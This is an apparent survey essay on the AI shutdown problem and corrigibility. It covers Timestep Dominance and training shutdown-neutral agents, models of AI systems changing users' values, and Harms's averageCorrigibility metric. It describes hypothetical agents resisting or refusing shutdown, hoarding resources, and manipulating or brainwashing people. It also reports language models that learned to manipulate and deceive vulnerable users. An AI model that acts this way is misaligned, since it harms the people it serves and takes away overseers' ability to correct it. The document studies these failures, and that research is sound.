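|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Total 1 (90% likely) | Total **3** (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | Total 0 (10% likely) | Total 2 (90% likely) | **1.8** |

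An agent that maximises the expected total will block the shutdown button. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance must leave the button alone, because it compares the totals separately for each possible shutdown time and ignores the probabilities. This agent never resists shutdown if resisting always uses up resources that could have earned something and has no benefit for a given shutdown time.

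Such an agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 10 at every later step. Neither option timestep-dominates the other, because the first is better if shutdown comes at step 2 and the second is better if it comes later. The agent therefore needs another rule to choose between them. In a later version of the proposal, it maximises expected value as if it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at each step, so it chooses the second option when that probability is small.

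The agent can also avoid accidents, because length depends only on when the people in charge shut it down. Suppose they will shut it down at step 6 in any case. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of earning 1 at each of five steps or earning 1 at the first step and nothing after that, for an expected total of 3. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it earns a total of 4, so it waits.

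However, the agent will be reckless about getting itself shut down. Suppose working earns $1 and stealing earns $2, and the agent earns another $100 if it avoids shutdown. Working has a 1% chance of leading to shutdown and stealing has a 99% chance. The agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down, even though its expected total is only $3, compared with $100 for working. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. He also argues that this recklessness is unavoidable, because the same numbers could describe a choice between disabling the shutdown button (in place of working) and getting on with the job (in place of stealing). An agent that declined to steal because of the risk of shutdown would therefore also disable the button.

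The assumption that resisting shutdown only uses up resources can be false. An agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. Or it might take successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to achieve more in the runs where it resisted and survived. In the table, if blocking the button and reaching step 2 led the agent to expect 10 at that step, its total for a shutdown at step 3 would be 10 instead of 2, and neither action would dominate. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, and argues that the agent would put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of its power.

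### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce POST in simple agents that collect coins on small grids. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

They grouped runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often in that series. In run i, a coin of value c earned

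0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. If the first three runs were all long, collecting everything in the fourth would earn about 0.85 in another long run and 1.17 in a short one. The agent couldn't tell one run in a series from another, so it couldn't alternate between lengths by following a fixed rule. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within it.

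Ten agents trained with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. Both groups had a discount factor of 0.95 within a run. Usefulness is the fraction of the available discounted value that an agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length was, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 if it chose each length equally often.

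| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The agents with the ordinary reward almost always pressed the button. The neutral agents pressed it about half the time and went for the best coin whether or not they did. In this setting, they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the agents with the ordinary reward.

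The formula requires a value for m, which designers of more advanced agents might not know. In a further test, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100, keeping the other at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time, so its choice is still random but far from an even split.

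These agents stored a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, in grids where every action had a predictable result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes later work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that applies the same kind of reward to deep reinforcement learning, in which agents use neural networks.

There is a larger gap between choosing lengths at random in training and accepting shutdown in the real world. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that gave something up to change the odds between lengths would be like a person who chooses to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to discourage such self-defeating behaviour in capable agents, but describe the detailed argument as somewhat speculative. They plan to test it in grids where the button delays shutdown only some of the time.

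## When the person's values change from step to step

An agent that maximises a person's satisfaction can also raise its total by changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It then supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

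### A model with changing values

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, a single reward function scores what happens at each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this model to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) by adding a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state.

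The same event can therefore have several scores, and the designer has to decide which one enters the sum. One choice is real-time reward, which scores each step by the values the person holds at that step:

u(t) = R_θ(t)(what happens at step t)

This measure scores each event by the values the person holds when it happens. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this measure, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

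Influence has to be defined relative to a baseline, and the model uses the null policy, which does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the values she will hold at each step, compared with the null policy. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person, even if only as a side effect.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

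In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He believes in the theories at the step after he sees them, and returns to his natural state if left alone. The actions have the following scores under his two sets of values.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural values | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced values | −100 | 100 |

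Bob starts with his natural values. Showing him the theories at every step gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, so the real-time total over T steps is 100(T − 2). Leaving him alone gives a total of 10T. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better, with a total of 20 against 0. Influencing him is better over three steps, with 100 against 30, and over ten, with 800 against 100. For any window longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

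Under Bob's natural values, those ten steps score −1,000. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to like them, but real-time reward doesn't include this preference after the first step.

An evaluator-based measure would include it, by letting the Bob at each step score the whole window, but the result here would be the same. The first Bob gives the influenced history −100T and each of the T − 1 later Bobs gives it +100T, for a total of 100T(T − 2). Leaving him alone totals 10T². Both totals are T times the real-time ones, so influence still scores higher for any window longer than two steps.

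A defender of the sum might accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of different selves are on the same scale. The result depends on this assumption. Dividing the influenced Bob's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but the total for influencing him becomes 10T − 110, which is always less than 10T.

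Another possible defence is that the original Bob would have given a lower first score if he had minded enough. To protect himself over 100 steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −8,900, and a longer window would require an even lower score. The influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, the original Bob could then lower his again, and this could continue without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

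Another difficulty would remain even with better numbers. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want this now but will be glad of it once she has more energy. Her example has the same states, actions and numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in practice. Methods for learning rewards already have trouble separating what people value from what they believe and how they feel, and Bob's case is arguably a change of belief.

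### Longer and shorter windows

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long windows. It applies when

- there are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a predictable result;
- the person has two possible sets of values and starts with the first;
- only one particular action, in a state the agent can reach, changes her values, and the change is permanent.

Suppose some policy changes the person's values and afterwards has a higher long-run average real-time reward than any policy that never changes them. Then, if the window is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her values.

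The proof works because bringing about the change causes a finite loss, while the advantage afterwards accumulates without limit. As with reorganising the mailroom, the change is worthwhile once enough steps follow to make up for the loss. In Bob's case the first step loses 110 and each later one gains 90, so two later steps are enough. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the agent leaves him alone. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since a good teacher who makes a pupil enjoy mathematics could meet the same conditions.

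Shortening the window prevents influence that takes many steps to carry out or to produce a benefit, but it can make other kinds of influence worthwhile. In the paper's example, clickbait gets a better response than ordinary news at first, then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. An agent that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait to a user who isn't yet disillusioned. With two steps, it shows news first and saves the clickbait for the last step, when the resulting disillusionment falls outside the window. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted.

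Some influence is worthwhile only in windows of medium length. In one constructed example, the agent must commit at the start to either influencing a person or leaving her alone. Leaving her alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 at each of the first two steps, 9 at the third, and 1 less at each step after that. The totals for influencing her and leaving her alone are 4 and 5 over five steps, 10 and 6 over six steps, and 15 and 16 over 16 steps. In another example, influence is best for every odd number of steps and worst for every even number, so no choice of window is safe in general.

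### Influence that every version of the person opposes

Bob's two selves disagree about what the agent should do. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which the selves agree, but an agent maximising real-time reward still acts against what they want.

| | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5 | 0 |
| Changed values | 25 | 20 |

As in Bob's example, influence gives the person the changed values at the next step, and leaving her alone restores the original ones. She prefers to be left alone under both sets of values. But each act of influence subtracts 5 at the current step and adds 20 at the next, so it raises the total at every step except the last. Over ten steps, influencing her at the first nine gives a total of 185, compared with 50 for always leaving her alone.

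Scoring all ten steps with either set of values would favor the null policy, by 50 to 5 with the original values and by 250 to 205 with the changed ones. An evaluator-based sum would still favor influencing her. The person at the first step would give the influenced history 5 and the person at each of the nine later steps would give it 205, for a total of 1,850, compared with 500 if the agent left her alone. The influenced total is higher because she scores more generously after her values change.

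Subtracting 20 from both changed scores turns them into 5 and 0. The person's preferences stay the same, but the incentive to influence her disappears. Shifting one set of values by a constant can change the agent's choices even when the number of steps is fixed, because the agent's actions determine how many steps are scored with that set.

Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that the agent should move her to the state where she experiences more reward. They answer that when all her selves agree, the agent should respect their judgement. The reply is stronger if the numbers measure pleasure, because 20 extra points per step may then be a real benefit. If the numbers only record what she wants the agent to do, the gap between the two scales has no obvious meaning.

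### Scoring every step by the first values

A designer could avoid the incentive to create generous judges by scoring every step with the values the person held at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward:

u(t) = R_θ(1)(what happens at step t)

If Bob starts with his natural values, the agent leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the designer records his values, the agent keeps showing them to him. If he then recovered by chance, the agent would influence him back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them on his own. Recording the values again periodically may not help, because a person the agent has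 kept in one state may express the same preferences again.

Lock-in can also give the agent a reason to obstruct people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a human player and a robot make onion soup. At first the player enjoys only delivering the finished soup, but doing any task makes her enjoy that task more. A robot maximising her initial reward might stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would help the team, because she would then spend more time on onions and less on deliveries. A robot maximising real-time reward might instead block the plates until she takes up onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked handling onions.

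Initial reward also doesn't always preserve the initial values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but living as a poet would make him averse to it. Under initial reward, the assistant should encourage him and never stop, even though his life scores −10 per step under his later values. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the numbers can make this loss arbitrarily large.

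### Eight ways to choose the values

They compare eight objectives. The table's third column gives the result for Bob when he starts with his natural values and the window is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Values that score step t | Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at step t | Influenced | Rewards the agent for creating values that give higher scores |
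| Final reward | Those held at the end | Influenced | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay even in a one-step window |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Left alone | Locks in the first values, and may make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at step t under the null policy | Left alone | Gives no credit for helping values improve, and still turns the reluctant man into a poet |
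| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at step t, but the agent may not influence them | Left alone | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held at step t, with no regard for later steps | Left alone | Makes the agent less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody must choose the set, and satisfying it may still change the person's values |
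| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each scoring the whole window | Left alone | Often permits only the null policy |

Carroll and colleagues propose two objectives of their own, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. Under ParetoUD, a policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as the null policy under every set of values that the person could come to hold. The agent then chooses a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can improve on under one set of values without doing worse under another. The method never adds together scores from different sets of values, so their scales don't have to match.

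This criterion can permit an AI system to influence a person's values. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all consider staying stuck the worst result. Either kind of persuasion therefore qualifies, whereas for Bob only the null policy qualifies.

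All of these objectives except the myopic one add up timesteps with equal weight, so equal weighting doesn't determine which version of the person should score the outcomes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer must either accept an overly cautious agent or make a difficult moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. The averageCorrigibility metric instead includes a separate term that discourages changes to the person's values.

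Existing training methods don't fit neatly into these categories, and Carroll and colleagues stress that their comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people typically compare a model's finished responses, resembles final reward because people judge a response after it has had its effect. It also resembles myopic reward if each response counts as a single step. It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. For example, a recommender may choose each video separately, by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. If its designers repeatedly retrain it on the results, it can converge on the policy that is best for the whole session, including any influence on the user that extends viewing.

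### Tests and later replies

Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and hypothetical. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested a related worry in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This is evidence that models can learn to influence the people who rate them. It is weaker evidence for the theorem about long windows, because a model can get a good rating by deceiving a user without changing what that user values.

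More recent papers tend to accept the diagnosis. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes two ways current methods assume that values don't change. Developers may adopt a fixed set of values as the target for everyone, or a personalised assistant may treat its current estimate of a user's preferences as the target. Neither approach accounts for later changes in the user or society.

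*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from the DR-MDP work that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It argues for governing this influence responsibly instead of seeking a theoretical guarantee of neutrality, and criticises Carroll and colleagues for leaving out the idea that values have layers. Responsible governance is a reasonable response to eight flawed objectives, but it still requires a standard for which changes in a person are acceptable.

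### Averaging over a person's selves

People face the same problem when they make decisions that will change their values, such as whether to have a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that a person should then choose on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a utility to each way the world might turn out, and she should maximise the expected value of a weighted average of these utilities. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes the person as a kind of corporate entity made up of selves with different values. With one self per timestep and equal weights, his average is an evaluator-based sum divided by the number of steps.

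One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, which would frustrate her given her current values. But the training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

Suppose Aneri's present self gives the police career 2 out of 10, each later police-officer self gives it 9, and all her selves on the conservation path give that career 8. Leaving aside her past selves, if she has n future selves, the police career averages (2 + 9n)/(n + 1) under equal weights, which exceeds conservation's 8 when n is above 6. If her present self had half the total weight, the police career would score 5.5, however long it lasted.

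Pettigrew considers an argument for equal weights based on exploitation. If a person always gives most weight to her current self, her preferences will change over time, and others can profit from this. He imagines preferring a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. In the morning he turns down a free ticket for *In the Heights* and pays a little for *Hamilton*. In the afternoon he pays again to switch, so he has paid twice and holds the ticket he first turned down. Keeping the same weights throughout life would prevent this kind of reversal, and giving every self equal weight seems to be the only principled way to set them.

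Pettigrew rejects the argument for two reasons. The first is that it may alienate a person from her decisions. She may share few memories, beliefs or character traits with the self she will be in fifty years. If that self counts as much as her present one, her decisions may seem to come from a stranger. Pettigrew borrows this worry from a well-known criticism of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian can answer that morality requires people to look beyond their own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer fails for rational choice, where there is no comparable reason to require people to do so.

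His second reason is that being open to exploitation doesn't make someone irrational. Most people will never meet a friend with that pair of offers. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid the trap, but if the only choice came in the morning, she would choose the ticket that Pettigrew's morning self likes less. No unchanging set of preferences does better than his changing ones in every situation by the standards of all his selves.

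Both replies are weaker when an AI agent acts on somebody's behalf. The agent has no present self that equal weights could alienate it from, although the person it serves might still find its decisions alien. It may also meet many people who want to find a sequence of offers they can profit from. But even if the case for fixed weights is stronger for such an agent, equal weights still give it a reason to produce selves who approve of what it has done.

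Pettigrew discusses a similar problem in a paper on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that make one option more likely. A common test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that some nudges change the person's values, so that she approves only because the nudge worked. Pettigrew takes up this objection, which also applies to final reward.

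### Averaging to make an AI accept new goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has proposed building Pettigrew's theory into an AI so that it lets people change its goals. The AI's present and future goals then play the role of the selves. Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* describes an agent that gets 1 point per paperclip and has made 500. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or accept a new goal that gives 10 points per staple and make 500 staples instead.

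| | Present goal's score | Future goal's score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary agent looks only at the first column and refuses. An agent that averages the two goals accepts.

Goldstein says the method works only if the agent trusts people to install the goal they promised and the new goal offers more points for comparable work. The second condition is demanding. If each staple is worth x points, accepting the correction yields an average of 250 + 250x points, so the agent accepts only if x is above 3. If a staple were worth 1 point, the same as a paperclip, the agent would resist the correction.

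The reverse problem is that the agent will want more generous goals whether or not people want it to have them. It could spend its time finding a way to switch to a goal that gives 10 points per paperclip, or manipulate people into making the switch. Goldstein cites Pettigrew's warning that equal weights will often favour whichever option creates the utilities that assign the highest value to the resulting world. This is the same incentive as in Carroll and colleagues' appendix example, but here the high scores come from the agent's future goal.

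His first remedy is to give less weight to more generous goals. If the present goal has weight w, accepting scores 500w + 5,000(1 − w), which equals 1,000 when w is 8/9. For a goal worth 100 points per staple, w has to be about 0.99. These weights make the agent indifferent to the change, so it has no reason to manipulate anybody, but it also no longer has a reason to welcome the change. The remedy also gives up equal weights. It doesn't help with the correction to 1 point per staple, because accepting scores 500 under both goals, so the average is 500 whatever the weights.

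Under the second remedy, the agent averages over present and future goals only for actions that take little effort, and judges all others by its present goal. Accepting an offer from its designers is easy, while manipulating them is usually hard, so people could control which changes it considers. Goldstein acknowledges that the agent might still take many small, easy actions that each make a better goal slightly more likely. When a commenter asked how to measure effort, he suggested counting either the computation an action uses or the basic steps it contains, and called both ideas sketchy.

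Goldstein also assumes that the agent gives no weight to its past goals, because any such weight would limit how far people could change it. This conflicts with the argument for equal weights that Pettigrew considered. An agent that drops each goal once people replace it doesn't keep the same weights over time, so it could be exploited through a sequence of changes. It could avoid this by keeping every old goal at full weight, but then it would have to weigh each new instruction against all the earlier ones.

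## The averageCorrigibility metric and why its author rejected it

The averageCorrigibility metric, which Max Harms published in 2024, takes the successive versions of the person an agent serves, scores how much control each one has, and averages the scores. Goldstein's agent, by contrast, averages over its own successive goals. Harms works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he joined in 2017, according to MIRI's profile *Max Harms*. In *0. CAST*, the introduction to a series of essays, he says the most prudent course would be to halt work on more capable AI for now. If people go ahead anyway, he wants corrigibility to be the system's only goal, a strategy he calls Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST).

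Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that works to keep its principal able to find and fix its flaws and the consequences of its actions. He treats this mainly as giving the principal power, so his metric starts with a definition of power.

### How far an order shapes the outcome

Harms measures a person's power by how much better the world turns out, by a given set of values, when her actions express those values. Let v and v′ be two sets of values, each of which assigns outcomes a score between −100 and 100. The calculation compares two situations, and in both of them the person's real values are v′, which other people may be able to read in her face. In one situation she acts as someone with values v would act, and the outcome is d. In the other she acts on her real values, and the outcome is d′. Her power is then

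power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where x is the state of her environment and the expectation covers random draws of v and v′.

Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. In the example, v assigns −50 to broccoli, 10 to cake and 80 to pizza, and v′ assigns each dish a random whole number from −100 to 100. Alice orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

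| What the servants do | Value by v if she orders by v | Value by v if she orders by v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she ordered | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her mind and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The middle columns are averages. With perfect servants, for example, ordering by v is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. An order based on random values is equally likely to bring any of the three dishes, so it is worth their average, 13.3.

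If servants read Alice's mind and bring her favourite dish every night, her power is zero because her orders make no difference. Her power is also zero if she is forced to order pizza whatever she wants, because her order then doesn't depend on her values. Harms had first tried comparing her action with doing nothing, but he gave that up because an AI that watched her body language could wait for her to do anything at all and then rearrange the world to her taste. The older formula would have counted this as her power.

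The table covers only one choice of v. Full power averages over every choice of v, and for this menu it is about 23 for the servants who obey 70% of the time and about 43 for the perfect ones.

Harms draws both v and v′ from a fixed distribution, Q, which gives more probability to simpler values. If they came from the person's real distribution of values instead, and the agent knew her values for certain, v and v′ would always be the same and her power would be zero. The agent could then usually raise her power by making her values more random. Fixing Q in advance removes this incentive.

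### Empowerment and similarity

Empowerment is the person's expected power under the agent's policy minus her expected power under the null policy. An agent that did nothing but empower people would have no objection to brainwashing them, since Q stays the same whatever they actually come to want. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a similarity term:

corrigibility = empowerment × sim

The term sim compares the principal's probable values under the agent's policy with her probable values under the null policy. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms suggests exp(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

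Suppose a principal has a 50% chance of becoming a vegetarian if the agent does nothing and a 90% chance if it follows some policy. D is then about 0.37 and sim about 0.69, so the policy must deliver about 45% more empowerment to score as well as one that leaves her chances at 50%. Harms multiplied empowerment by sim because he saw no principled way to weight the two in a sum. He asks, for example, how much change in somebody's values 15 units of empowerment would be worth.

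Subtracting the null policy's power would make no difference on its own, because it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. It matters in a product, because it determines which policies score zero and which score below zero.

### One score for every timestep

Harms first applied the formula to a small shutdown problem in which the agent acts, the principal gives an order, and the agent acts again. The agent does well in this problem. Even if it is nearly certain that the principal wants it off, it doesn't switch itself off before she speaks, because it then couldn't respond to a different order. It shuts down when she tells it to, because obeying gives her order its effect. But before the order, the agent does nothing useful except prepare for it. To model a principal who first asks for work and later for shutdown, Harms needed more than one timestep.

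He gives each timestep its own environment, its own values for the principal and its own action by her. Power, empowerment and similarity are then defined separately for each step, and over a finite window

averageCorrigibility(π) = (1/T) × [empowerment₁(π) × sim₁(π) + … + empowerment_T(π) × sim_T(π)]

where π is the agent's policy.

The outcomes that v scores span the whole history instead of being divided in this way. Harms thought it would be silly to assume that people can't care about the future or the past, so the principal at every step may value all of it. This makes the measure evaluator-based. The principal at step 5 can have power over what happens at step 80, if the agent does at step 80 what she asked for at step 5.

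Unlike the evaluator-based sums in earlier examples, this measure scores the history with hypothetical values drawn from Q, and the principal's actual values affect only sim. The agent therefore can't raise its total by making her a more generous judge, as it could under Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward. The fixed range from −100 to 100 also puts the principals at different steps on a common scale.

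Harms nevertheless concluded that the metric was wrong. He described three kinds of behaviour it would produce over many timesteps, and thought any one of them was reason enough to reject a policy chosen for its high score.

### An old command keeps its claim

Suppose the principal tells the agent at the first step to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Harms says that if doing so would best empower the person she was at that step, the agent will be inclined towards paperclips forever after. The first step stays in the average even if she repeatedly says she has changed her mind.

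This is true of the formula, but an agent inclined towards making paperclips won't necessarily make them. The first principal's score has a weight of 1/T, the same as everybody else's. If the 99 principals after her all object to her command, and each has as much at stake in the decision as she does, they outweigh her 99 to 1. Scores run from −100 to 100, so she can have at most 200 points at stake, which would outweigh the 99 objections only if the objectors had less than about 2 points each at stake on average.

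Old commands have more influence on the agent when the principal has repeated them. Suppose an agent decides each week, for 100 weeks, whether a community hall will be a library or a gym. The owner gives an order every week, and in each week cares equally about how the hall is used in all 100. The agent has no view about which use the owner will prefer in later weeks, so it decides based on the orders it has already received.

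If the owner asks for a library for 30 weeks and then for a gym, the hall stays a library for another 30 weeks. Only in week 61 do orders for the gym outnumber orders for the library, by 31 to 30. A preference she has held for n weeks therefore takes n more weeks to overturn. If she changes her mind after 50 weeks or more, the gym never gets ahead, and the agent may disregard her orders for the rest of the window. With an event-based measure, the hall would become a gym in week 31.

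A single early order can still last through the whole window if nobody later says anything about the subject, or if later principals object but care very little. An order to use up the world is the least likely to prevail, because carrying it out would take away every later principal's options.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), a research plan for training corrigible systems, proposes testing whether a model prioritizes new directives over earlier instructions that conflict with them. The agent with the hall would fail this test for 30 weeks and then pass it.

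Harms was unsure whether it was good or bad that old commands persist. If the principal tells the agent to make the world good and later develops a brain tumour that changes her judgement, the old command still counts. In the hall example, though, that command protects her only for as long as it had stood before she fell ill. If the tumour came first, the same rule would protect the orders she gave while it affected her judgement.

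### Refusing shutdown for the sake of later principals

The agent that obeyed a shutdown order in the small problem might refuse one in a long window. Switching off gives the current principal what she asked for, but it leaves the principals at all later steps without a powerful, obedient agent. This gives the agent a reason to stay on even if it gains nothing directly from running, in addition to the general incentive to survive.

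For example, suppose the window is 100 steps long and the agent is ordered to shut down at step 10. Obeying is worth 1 to the principal who gives the order, and a running agent is worth b to each of the 90 later principals. Refusing loses 1 and gains 90b, so the agent refuses if b is above 1/90. For an order at step 50, the threshold is 1/50, and at step 90 it is 1/10. At step 100 there are no later principals, so the agent obeys.

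Repeating the order helps, but slowly. Suppose the principal asks for shutdown at every step from step 10 onwards, and a shutdown at any time is worth 1 to each version of her that has asked so far. If b is 0.1, the agent shuts down at step 18, when the nine versions that have asked outweigh the 82 later ones at 0.1 each. If b is 0.5, it shuts down at step 40.

Learning that she will go on wanting it off does not make the agent give in sooner. The metric measures the power of later principals with values drawn from Q, whatever the agent knows about the real people. As Harms points out, no amount of evidence about their wishes would therefore change the agent's reasoning. The fixed distribution removed the incentive to scramble people's values, but it also prevents the agent from using what it knows about them.

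How serious this is depends on what shutdown involves. If anyone can switch the agent back on by pressing a button, later principals lose almost nothing when it obeys, and b may well be below 1/90. If shutdown is permanent, or if the agent would lose its resources, b could be large.

Harms raises the same problem about spending. The agent may refuse to use up resources because later principals might want them. This reason can be strong even when the resources don't grow. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two projects, once. Each principal's score rises by 1 if the agent chooses the project she favours and falls by 1 if it chooses the other. The agent treats each later principal as equally likely to favour either project.

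If the agent obeys the principal at step 1, she gains 1 and the others neither gain nor lose on average, so the expected total is 1. If it waits to hear from ten principals and follows the majority, the expected total is about 2.5, and with 100 principals it is about 8. Unless waiting reduces the total, the best policy is to refuse every request to spend the money until the last step.

Corrigibility, as Harms understands it, includes some caution about using resources. Potham and Harms's appendix gives the example of an agent that notices it is using more resources than it needs. It reasons that the principal can always have resources used later but can't get back what has been used, so it cuts its consumption to 80% and asks her whether this was the right choice. The averageCorrigibility agent has the same reason to save, but it could keep saving even after she told it to stop.

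### Copying a change it should prevent

The similarity term compares the principal's values with those she would have had under the null policy. Over one step, those are roughly the values she already has, but over many steps they depend on how events would have unfolded if the agent had done nothing. Harms argues that if the agent did nothing for a long time, the principal would probably switch it off and build another AI. If that AI then changed her values, the similarity term would use the changed values as its standard, and the real agent would be under pressure to change her in the same way.

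Suppose the replacement would have given the principal an 80% chance of holding some new conviction by step 50, but she has only a 10% chance of reaching it if the real agent leaves her alone. Harms's exponential formula then gives a sim of about 0.32, so leaving her alone must provide more than three times as much empowerment to score as well as an action that matches the replacement's 80%. Harms adds that this pressure could reinforce itself, because a replacement AI built the same way would be under similar pressure to copy what another AI would have done.

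The same arithmetic applies when the influence comes from other people. Suppose a propagandist would have won the principal over with 80% probability, and she asks the agent for protection. Protecting her would lower sim by making her values differ from the baseline. When a reader raised this problem, Harms agreed and added that the agent couldn't even let her use a tool such as a fortress to keep the propagandist out. He had already accepted that the term would discourage harmless influence, such as talking to her about the history of philosophy.

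Multiplying empowerment by sim and then adding over time can also reward the brainwashing that sim is meant to discourage. In a single step, the best policy never has negative corrigibility, because doing nothing scores zero. Over many steps, the best policy may disempower some principals in order to empower others, and a lower sim for the principals it has harmed brings their negative product closer to zero. Suppose a policy gives 50 principals an empowerment of 20 and the other 50 an empowerment of −10. If sim is 1 throughout, the average is 5. If the agent changes the values of the disempowered principals until their sim is 0.1, and nothing else changes, the average rises to 9.5.

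Harms decided that he had taken a wrong step somewhere, then sketched a version that puts much more weight on the present.

### The minus sign

Harms warned in 2024 that all his formulas were wrong and incomplete. He called it a grave mistake to make them central to training a very capable AI, and preferred to train on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. Even so, the research plan he wrote with Potham the next year lists reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility metric as one of five training methods, and cites his earlier work for the metric. Probably no one has tried this at scale. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work had followed from CAST.

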